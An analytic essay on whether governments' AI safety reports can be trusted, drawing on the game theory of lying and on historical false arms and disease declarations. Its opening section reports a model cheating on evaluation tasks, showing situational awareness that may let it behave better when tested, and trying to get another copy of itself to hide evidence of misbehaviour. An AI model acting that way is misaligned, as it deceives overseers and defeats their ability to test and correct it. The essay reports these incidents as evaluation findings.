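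METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had given a range of only 75 to 350 minutes.

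If the United States and China had agreed to report any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the American government could have honestly said that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the limit. Chinese scientists could have scored the same attempts differently and found that its time horizon was more than six times the limit. A dishonest government could choose the scoring rule that suited it and make the same report as an honest one.

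METR considered these figures alongside other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and therefore didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but if a developer made it dishonestly, it would be hard to prove later that the developer had been lying.

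A model that can recognize a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which is another source of honest error. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that conventional testing before release can't determine whether they have, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

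### How honest mistakes protect liars

Sobel's theory of credibility is less encouraging when honest people can make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend it to insiders whose announcements move asset prices. Because the insiders' information is noisy, a false announcement may be a mistake or a lie, and the public has trouble telling which. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

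Suppose B is 75% sure A is honest. If honest governments never made mistakes, one false report would reduce that to zero. But suppose 10% of an honest government's safety claims turn out to be wrong, compared with 40% of the claims of a government that reports safety whatever its tests show. After one false claim, B would still be 43% sure A was honest, and four correct claims in a row would bring that back above 75%.

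A state that lies only occasionally is much harder to catch. Perhaps 15% of its claims would be wrong, compared with 10% for an honest state. Even if the truth about every model eventually came out, B would need about 180 reports, on average, for its trust to fall from 75% to 25%. Two governments that exchange a few reports a year would take decades to collect that many.

Benabou and Laroque suggest that when honesty is hard to verify, markets may need restrictions on trading by insiders. Such restrictions reduce what an insider can gain from a lie without making the lie easier to detect. B could similarly relax its precautions only in small, reversible steps, so that any one false report is worth less to A.

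B could instead punish every false claim, including honest mistakes. This deters liars but also hurts honest governments. The problem is familiar from the theory of repeated games with noisy monitoring, where each side sees only an imperfect sign of what the other has done. Even if B is convinced that A made an honest mistake, it may still have to punish A, because A would start lying if mistakes always went unpunished.

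The simple model of repeated reporting shows how large this effect is. With *g* = *v* and *δ* = 0.9, an exposure rate of 11% a year was enough to make honesty the better choice. Suppose an honest government has a chance *e* each year of making a claim that turns out to be wrong, and that any such error ends cooperation for good. Cooperation is then worth *v*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *e*)) instead of *v*/(1 − *δ*). If *e* is 10%, its value falls from ten years' worth of benefits to about 5.3. A liar then has less to lose, so a lie must add at least 21 percentage points to the chance of a break for the government to prefer honesty. Even if nobody ever lies, cooperation has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

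If B forgives half of all false claims, cooperation is worth 6.9 years of benefits to an honest government. But B then also forgives half of the lies it discovers, so the extra chance of exposure needed to deter lying rises to 32%.

B can do better by judging several reports together. If it ends cooperation only when at least three claims in a batch of ten prove wrong, an honest government with a 10% error rate has a 7% chance of losing B's cooperation, while a government whose claims are wrong 40% of the time has an 83% chance. But B must eventually be able to check all ten reports, and a government that keeps count could still risk one or two valuable lies in each batch.

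Promises have a similar problem. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) consider a player who announces what it will do but sometimes can't do it. An honest player keeps its word whenever it can, but others see only whether it kept its word in the past. If a government promised to keep certain safeguards running and then didn't, its record would look the same whether the cause was a technical failure or it had never meant to keep the promise.

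### Precise claims about procedure

One reply is that A should describe what it did, as well as what it believes about the model. A can be honestly mistaken in saying "Our model is not dangerous", but it is much harder to be honestly mistaken about having run a particular test on a particular version, with stated prompts, number of attempts and rule for cheating. If the full records later emerge, investigators can decide whether the description was true without agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

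In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR gave the result under all three scoring rules, explained what it counted as cheating and said that it didn't trust any of the figures. If the model later turns out to have a time horizon of 100 hours, nobody could fairly accuse METR of lying about its tests. A government that had seen all three results but reported only "about 11 hours" would have less of an excuse.

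B could then punish false descriptions of procedure heavily and mistaken judgements about capability more lightly. Honest errors about procedure should be rare. If they happen in 1% of years instead of 10%, the extra risk of exposure needed to deter lying in the repeated-reporting model falls from 21% to 12%, almost as low as it would be without honest errors. Precise reporting therefore makes a modest chance of exposure a better deterrent, even if it doesn't make exposure more likely.

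Someone still has to keep the records and be free to reveal them. A developer could delete an embarrassing log before anyone outside saw it. Outside evaluators may also be restricted in what they can reveal. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

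A truthful description of a test is also only as informative as the test itself. If B fully believes A's account, it can reach 90% confidence only if no more than one unsafe model in six would pass. B could have its own scientists estimate that rate before agreeing to rely on the test, but their estimate may be far too low if some models can detect when they are being tested.

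## How long past false declarations lasted and what exposure cost

Governments have made enough false declarations to each other about weapons and disease to give State B a rough idea of how likely a lie is to be exposed in a given year and how much the lying state then loses, neither of which can be worked out from a model. Some of these declarations were as specific as the most checkable claims in an AI safety report, giving a weight of plutonium or a count of hospital patients.

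### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, so Soviet statements under it are the closest precedent for a report that a rival cannot check. In June 1975 the Soviet delegate told a disarmament conference in Geneva that his country possessed none of the agents or weapons the treaty covers. His government had already set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug laboratories that worked on weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an effort that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

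On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported an outbreak within months. When the American government asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials said that people had eaten contaminated meat. Soviet doctors were still presenting this story to American audiences in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted about the outbreak, thought it plausible.

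Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. His account convinced the British and American governments that the programme existed, and they confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private the next year. Their Soviet hosts still denied everything when British and American experts visited four of the laboratories in January 1991.

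Public confirmation came only in 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, said that military work had caused it. His government also acknowledged the weapons programme that year. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States a few months later, so his evidence mostly added detail about the programme and its scale. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he blames the accident on workers who had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it.

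Physical proof came last. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the security police, and in 1993 they and American colleagues reported that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that on 2 April most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The denial therefore lasted 14 years before a rival had an insider's account, and 17 before the government admitted the truth. The accident raised strong suspicion within a year, but confirmation took another decade. Exposure also had very few consequences. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account secret, imposed no sanctions and went on negotiating arms reductions. By the time of the admission, the state that had lied no longer existed, and the United States later paid to convert some of the laboratories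 to peaceful research.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help guide defensive missiles. In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

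The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation. The Soviet government couldn't hide the building, so the dispute was over its purpose, which photographs couldn't settle for everyone. Three American congressmen toured the site in September 1987 and were less alarmed than the administration. The Soviet government kept denying the violation until October 1989, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation all along.

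In this case the lie probably cost more than it saved. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners chose the inland site largely because building in the far north would have been more expensive. They later had to tear down a radar they had worked on for years. In 1988 the United States also announced that it would conclude no new strategic weapons treaty while the radar stood.

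### Declarations that inspectors could check

North Korea's best-known false declaration lasted less than a year. In May 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors arrived that month and later wiped surfaces in the plant to collect particles. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* explains that the mixture of isotopes in such a sample can show when the fuel was processed and how long it had been in a reactor. The North Korean samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991, so there had to be more plutonium than the government had declared.

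The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in April. But in October 1994 the United States promised North Korea two new reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The reactors were never finished, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

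Iraq had deceived the same agency for much longer. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the programme came to light only because Iraq lost the war. The Security Council then required Iraq to declare all its unconventional weapons and to get rid of them before the sanctions on its oil could end.

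In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no nuclear weapons programme and no biological weapons. The nuclear denial lasted 11 weeks. In late June, inspectors acting on intelligence photographed lorries carrying away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. On 7 July the government admitted to several enrichment projects.

Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme for four years, though inspectors doubted it from the start. Suppliers' records eventually showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and it could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 it admitted having produced anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it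 had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed all of these weapons. That was broadly true, but almost nobody believed it. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no such weapons left. The United States dismissed it within two weeks and invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no sign of biological weapons work after 1996.

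The declaration left gaps, for instance in its account of how Iraq had disposed of its anthrax. But Washington was so suspicious that it would have been hard to convince with any document. In the running example, the limit on *s*·(1 − *q*) falls from 1/6 to 1/81 if B starts out 10% confident instead of 60%.

Syria's declaration has been harder to settle. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Syria avoided this by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in October it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) helped to remove. By April 2014 the OPCW doubted the declaration enough to set up a special team to recheck it. Reuters reported in May 2015 that inspectors had found traces of chemicals linked to sarin and VX nerve agent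 at a military research site where Syria had declared no such work.

Syria amended its declaration repeatedly but never explained all the discrepancies. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. The chemical make-up of the sarin matched that of Syria's original stockpile. The United States fired missiles at an air base, and after another attack a year later it joined Britain and France in bombing suspected chemical sites. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. When Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, most of the special team's questions were still open. The next government acknowledged in March 2025 that remnants of his programme existed and promised to destroy them.

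### Seventeen days in Beijing

A false public health report can be exposed much faster, because many people in hospitals can count the sick. On 3 April 2003 China's health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that SARS, a new and often fatal lung infection, was under control and that Beijing had seen 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 patients in a single military hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which didn't broadcast his letter. *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April.

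Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) then visited military hospitals and said the city had many more cases than it had reported. On 20 April the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official case total from 37 to 339. The concealment had begun before the minister's announcement. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong in November 2002, and China reported nothing to the WHO until 11 February 2003.

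Three days after the dismissals, the WHO advised travellers to avoid Beijing. The episode also made later lies riskier, because it led governments to change the international health rules in 2005 so that the WHO could act on reports from unofficial sources.

### What the liars lost

The table lists the seven false claims. "Proof" here means public evidence or a public admission strong enough to persuade most outsiders. Deciding when that point was reached takes some judgement, especially for Syria.

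| False claim | Time to serious suspicion | Time to public proof | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union has no biological weapons (1975) | 5 years | 17 years | An accident, a defector and a change of government | Private protests and laboratory visits |
| The Krasnoyarsk radar tracks objects in space (1983) | None | 6 years | Satellite photographs, then an admission | A delayed arms treaty and the loss of the radar |
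| North Korea separated plutonium only once (1992) | A few months | 11 months | Plutonium particles | Referral to the Security Council, then a deal for fuel and reactors |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapons programme (1991) | Weeks | 11 weeks | Intelligence and inspectors | Sanctions continued |
| Iraq has no biological weapons (1991) | None | 4 years | Import records and a defector | Sanctions continued, and later true claims failed |
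| Syria has declared all its chemical weapons (2013) | 6 months | 1½ years | Chemical traces | Loss of voting rights, and air strikes after later attacks |
| Beijing has 12 SARS cases (2003) | Days | 17 days | A doctor's letter | Two dismissals and a travel warning |

Averaging these losses would make little sense. North Korea got a better offer after its exposure than it had before, although it might have got one by admitting everything. A government that expects that outcome sees no *L*, so a higher chance of exposure won't deter it. Iraq lost years of oil income and finally its government, but its sanctions began with the invasion of Kuwait, and Washington had reasons for war besides Iraq's declarations. The air strikes on Syria punished attacks on civilians. The formal penalty for Syria's incomplete declaration was the loss of its vote, more than seven years later.

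The Iraqi case is the best evidence that exposure can destroy the value of later reports, as the theory of repeated reporting requires. Saddam Hussein's government made false declarations in 1991, and their exposure helped discredit its largely true declaration in 2002. The case also shows a weakness in the theory, because the prospect of losing credibility did not stop him from lying in 1991, even though the loss turned out to be disastrous for him. He probably didn't expect the lies to matter so much or to come out so soon.

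China, which had replaced the people responsible, recovered from its exposure far more quickly. Guisinger and Smith expected that a country could repair its credibility this way when a bad reputation attaches to a person. Replacing officials is easy for the state, though, so the threat of exposure may frighten a health minister more than the leaders who can dismiss him. Yeltsin could similarly blame the Soviet leadership for the biological programme when he admitted to it.

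### From delays to yearly rates

A rough yearly exposure rate is the number of lies exposed divided by the total time they lasted. The seven delays to public proof were about 17, 6.2, 0.9, 0.2, 4.3, 1.5 and 0.05 years, which add up to about 30. Seven exposures in 30 years is 0.23 a year, or a 21% chance of exposure in any given year (one minus *e* to the power of −0.23).

But inspectors were working in the country in four of the seven cases. Those four lies lasted about seven years in total, which gives a yearly chance of exposure of 44%. The other three lasted about 23 years in total, which gives 12%, or 8% without SARS, where the evidence was patients in hospitals. Nothing agreed so far would send inspectors to American or Chinese AI laboratories, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. They fall on either side of the 11% a year that a patient government would have to face in the simplest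 model of repeated reporting.

These numbers are imprecise. Even if the rate of exposure is constant, three cases are compatible with anything from about 3% to 27% a year. The estimate also depends on the dates used, and rises from 12% to about 14% if the Soviet lie counts as exposed when Pasechnik talked to the British rather than when Yeltsin talked to a newspaper.

The rate of exposure doesn't seem to be constant either. Three of the seven lies came out within a year. The other four lasted a combined 25 years beyond their first year, a rate of about 15% a year. One explanation is that the lies that are easy to expose come out early, leaving the harder ones. A government that has kept up a lie for several years may then face a lower risk of exposure each year than it did at the start. For a patient government, much of the deterrent comes from the chance of exposure years later, so the deterrent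 would be weaker than a constant rate suggests.

### The lies that nobody found

All of these calculations leave out lies that were never exposed, which biases the estimated yearly chance of exposure upwards. Suppose three comparable lies have each gone 30 years without exposure. The seven known exposures are then spread over 120 years of lying instead of 30, and the yearly chance drops from 21% to just under 6%. With seven hidden lies instead of three, it would be about 3%. Nobody knows how many there are, because an undetected lie looks the same as an honest declaration.

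A historian can find seven cases partly because defectors talked, regimes fell or inspectors arrived. A lie told by a stable government, with no inspectors and few people in on it, would probably be missing from the list, and lies of that kind matter most for judging unverified AI safety reports.

Baker gives some reasons to think that few large nuclear secrets remain. States often want a bomb for deterrence or prestige, and a secret bomb provides neither. Of the ten states that most experts think have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. New leaders or new interests have also led governments to reveal old programmes, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Africa and Yugoslavia. A government would gain no deterrence or prestige by revealing a failed AI safety test, though new leaders might still want to blame one on their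 predecessors.

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme shows that a small programme can stay secret for years. The country built six weapons during the 1980s and dismantled them before its president disclosed the programme in a speech in March 1993. Foreign governments had suspected it for years, but the proof came from that speech. According to the National Academies, the programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at a time.

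Argentina did something similar with a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German intelligence files, reports that British analysts wrote several careful assessments of the country's nuclear plans in 1979 and 1980 without knowing the plant existed. Argentina's president announced it in November 1983. The study also reports that the CIA claimed in 1985 to have known about the plant since 1981, although no earlier assessment had mentioned it. A former Argentine official offered one possible explanation: an American diplomat had asked to see the site after looking at satellite images, but his hosts showed him a camouflaged version of it, and he went home without talking to anyone.

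### What inspectors and intelligence services caught

Baker's survey of nuclear treaties is more systematic than a list of famous cases, and its results depend heavily on what powers inspectors had. The strongest verification system in each of three fields (the spread of weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests) has no known major failure, though these systems have faced few real challenges. In the more than two decades that the IAEA has had wider powers to look for secret sites, Baker finds only one state known to have pursued a weapons programme while subject to them. This was Iran, where inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites.

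The older system, in which the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared, did much worse. Seven states are known to have sought nuclear weapons while bound by their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. According to Baker, inspectors noticed North Korea's false figures but missed the secret work in Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia while it was under way. None of the seven built a bomb while it was a member of the treaty. Governments gave the inspectors their wider powers because Iraq had come close to succeeding.

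Even a strong monitoring system can take years to lead to an accusation. The 1987 treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles had inspections and satellite monitoring. The United States first publicly accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile 26 years after the treaty took effect, and later withdrew. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, though the timing leaves room for doubt.

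Without a treaty, the receiver has to rely on its own intelligence services, and researchers disagree about how accurate such services have been. Alex Bollfrass, who compared declassified assessments from several countries, wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates of foreign nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time. He added that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, with the American claims about Iraq in 2003 as the major exception. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of other countries' nuclear intentions. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct, and analysts improved considerably after a poor start in the late 1950s.

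*Misunderestimation* (2006), an unpublished conference paper, came to almost the opposite conclusion. It examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The paper covers only estimates of how far along suspected programmes were. Many of the assessments in the other studies concerned states that had made no decision about building a bomb, so "no bomb soon" was a safe prediction.

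For the same reason, a service can be 90% accurate and still discover far fewer than 90% of secrets. If ten of 100 assessments concern a government that is hiding something, an analyst who believes every denial will be right 90 times and miss all ten. In the running example, *q* is the share of those ten that a service would catch, and none of these studies reports it.

The errors Bollfrass documents nevertheless follow a pattern that bears on false reports. Assessments were worse for larger and more complex programmes, even though analysts had more information about them. IAEA inspections improved the estimates, even for places that inspectors didn't visit. Analysts also learned from what governments refused to sign. India's rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept them alert, but they trusted a commitment that India had accepted and assumed it would not use plutonium from a reactor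 that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India used that plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. Analysts then gave less weight to such commitments, a small penalty of the kind that the theory of repeated reporting predicts.

### People, particles and small lies

Proof usually came from a person who had been involved or from a physical trace, and often from both together. The National Academies study helps explain why. A satellite can recognize a plutonium reactor large enough to make material for ten bombs a year, because it gives off as much heat as a small city. Finished weapons are harder to detect, since a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them and would need few guards and little power. The National Academies judge that the surest way to find such a store is for somebody who knows about it to talk.

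Technology can remove a trace that investigators used to rely on. Uranium enrichment plants were once giant factories that drew as much electricity as a city, but a gas centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for ten bombs a year uses about 300 kilowatts, roughly what a large commercial building needs. Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect. A lie about bomb material can therefore be much less likely to be exposed than it was when enrichment required those giant factories.

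The number of people involved matters for a similar reason. The National Academies estimate that a secret production programme needs at least several hundred workers. One of them may be enough to expose it. If each of 300 people had an independent one in 3,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance of exposure from that source would be about 10% that year, compared with 0.3% for a store that ten people knew about. The real chance can be much lower than this calculation suggests. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people and still kept its secret from its rivals for over a decade. Many of them knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more had a great deal to fear if they talked.

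Small omissions from a true declaration are the hardest to prove, because they can look like honest errors. The American government's records of its own plutonium are off by 2.8 tonnes, about 2.5% of everything it produced or acquired, because of bad measurements and old paperwork. The National Academies give the example of a state with 100 tonnes of bomb material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tonnes. If the state leaves 0.4 tonnes out of its declaration, it has a 94% chance of passing a purely statistical check. That much plutonium is enough for about 50 bombs by the IAEA's standard of 8 kilograms each. South Africa opened its records, sites and staff to the IAEA after 1993, but inspectors could still match its declared uranium only to within about 5%, or nearly one bomb's worth.

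## Whether a discovered lie is disclosed, believed and punished

In the yearly rates from past cases, a lie counts as exposed once there was public proof, even if the state that told it lost nothing. But a government deciding whether to lie cares about what it would lose. It loses something only if somebody discovers the lie, somebody who knows discloses it, other people believe the disclosure, and somebody imposes a penalty.

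Suppose, for illustration, that a lie has a 50% chance of being discovered, a discovered lie has a 50% chance of being disclosed, a disclosure has a 70% chance of being believed, and a believed disclosure has a 60% chance of leading to a penalty. Of 100 lies, 50 would be discovered, 25 would be disclosed, 17 or 18 of the disclosures would be believed, and 10 or 11 would lead to a penalty. The chance of punishment is therefore about 10%, which is the minimum needed to deter a lie, *G*/(*G* + *L*), when the loss is nine times the gain.

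Small errors in the four figures also compound. If each figure is ten percentage points higher, the chance of punishment is 20%, and if each is ten points lower, it is 5%. The historical rates also need to be reduced, because not every proven lie is punished. If only 60% of publicly proven lies bring a penalty, a 12% yearly chance of proof becomes about a 7% yearly chance of punishment.

### Why the discoverer may keep quiet

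According to *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019), governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they found out. If State B publishes a stolen test log, State A learns that somebody can read its laboratory's files and will try to cut off that access. A private protest would also alert State A, the government from which B most needs to hide its source. Britain and the United States could challenge Soviet leaders over Pasechnik's account partly because he had already defected.

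B therefore has a reason to save a good source for the most important lies. If a source would probably reveal one lie a year for the next five years, losing it to expose today's lie means missing about five later ones. B might not disclose a misreported failure rate even if it had the true figure.

An international organization can help if it can keep secrets. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. The inspectors can then collect their own samples, which can prove a violation without revealing the spy or satellite behind the tip. Carnegie and Carson tested this idea using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.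 The finding about facilities is less certain because nobody can count the ones that were never found.

This arrangement also gives the states that supply intelligence some influence over the organization and conflicts with its commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks for intelligence agencies and inspectors, but concludes that effective verification depends on sharing intelligence.

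If state B has evidence that state A lied in a safety report, and the two have only a direct channel, B can confront A, publish the evidence or say nothing. A trusted third party could take B's tip and then ask A for a particular test log, or run a particular test on a released model, without explaining its choice. Washington and Beijing have announced no such organization for AI.

A state may keep a violation secret to protect the rules as well as its sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by the violator. In slides for an early version of that work, Carnegie and Carson (2014) predict that an enforcing state will hide a violation if publicity won't make the violator comply and is likely to lead other states to break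 the rules too. Otherwise it will publicize what it knows. They planned to test this on 13 countries that, according to American intelligence, had nuclear weapons programmes but had not yet openly shown that they could build a bomb.

A false AI safety report could easily meet both conditions for silence. If A has hidden a dangerous model and won't give it up, exposing A might mainly persuade B's own companies, or a third country, that careful testing puts them at a disadvantage.

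### Accusations from a rival

B may benefit from publicly accusing A whether or not A lied, so outsiders have much the same reason to doubt the accusation as B had to doubt A's original report.

Outside confirmation makes an accusation much more credible if the accuser can't control it. For example, a third country might think there is a 30% chance that A's report is false, and expect B to accuse A 80% of the time if the report is false and 40% of the time if it is true. After an accusation, it should be about 46% sure that A lied. If an independent laboratory then confirms the accusation, and such laboratories confirm 70% of true accusations and 5% of false ones, the country's confidence rises to 92%. But if the laboratory works from files that B selected, and would confirm half of B's false accusations as well as 70% of its true ones, the country's confidence rises only to 55%.

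The United States has had trouble getting even its allies to believe its accusations. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, traces the problem to the Reagan administration's claims about "Yellow Rain", the supposed use of chemical and biological weapons by the Soviet Union and its allies in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to win support for the claims, and many friendly governments concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. The Clinton administration later struggled to convince others that Iran had illicit weapons programmes, or that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that other governments must sometimes find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. Governments may therefore be least likely to believe an accusation when believing it would oblige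 them to do something burdensome.

The US government's accusation in 2026 that Chinese companies had copied American AI models met similar doubts. The dispute concerns distillation, or training one model on the output of another, usually larger one. It involves one government accusing another country's companies of secret conduct in AI development, and a denial, though not a false safety report.

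An American company detected suspected data extraction well before the US government formally accused China. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service as early as 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts. In April, the White House publicly accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

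In July a senior White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Beijing responded by accusing many American companies of distilling Chinese models (Prothom Alo, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

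On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cyber defence agency, published a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI companies. It listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" the next day and said Washington was using distillation as a pretext for seeking a monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

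Most of the supporting evidence came from American AI companies, which compete with the accused. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. But when new claims that GPT-6 Astra had been copied appeared in October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish them. The companies may have the same problem as an intelligence service, because publishing how they identified the accounts could help the next copier avoid detection.

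More independent evidence came in November, when Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they showed that training on the output of American models had spread from research into industry, and that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper. This makes the general accusation much more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the six companies ran covert campaigns or what officials knew about them. Because distillation is legal and common, Beijing can accept much of the evidence and still deny that it is theft.

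### The violator's next calculation

Fred Iklé, who later ran the American government's arms control agency, thought the arms control debate of his day paid too much attention to detection. His RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. *After Detection—What?* (Iklé 1961) brought the argument to a wider audience. A state contemplating a violation, he argued, will consider both its chance of being caught and whether it can discourage, evade or put up with the response.

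Iklé considered four responses: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation to what it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further and punish the violator. He expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He also doubted that the injured country would keep up economic or political sanctions, since it might consider other policies towards the violator more important.

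Restoring the earlier situation is a weak deterrent too. The violator gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". *L* is then zero, so only certain detection deters. Punishment makes *L* positive, but it also burdens the injured country. Iklé wrote that such a country must be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a more intense arms race.

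Both governments' behaviour in the distillation dispute fits his account. Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft. On 20 September he announced that the AI dialogue with China had been established, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* in The Straits Times. He was threatening sanctions while leading talks that they might have endangered. Beijing tried to discourage a response by promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The Chinese laboratories may also have found a way around Anthropic's own response. Unnamed sources cited by IBTimes UK said that when Anthropic made its models harder to copy, the laboratories turned to OpenAI's.

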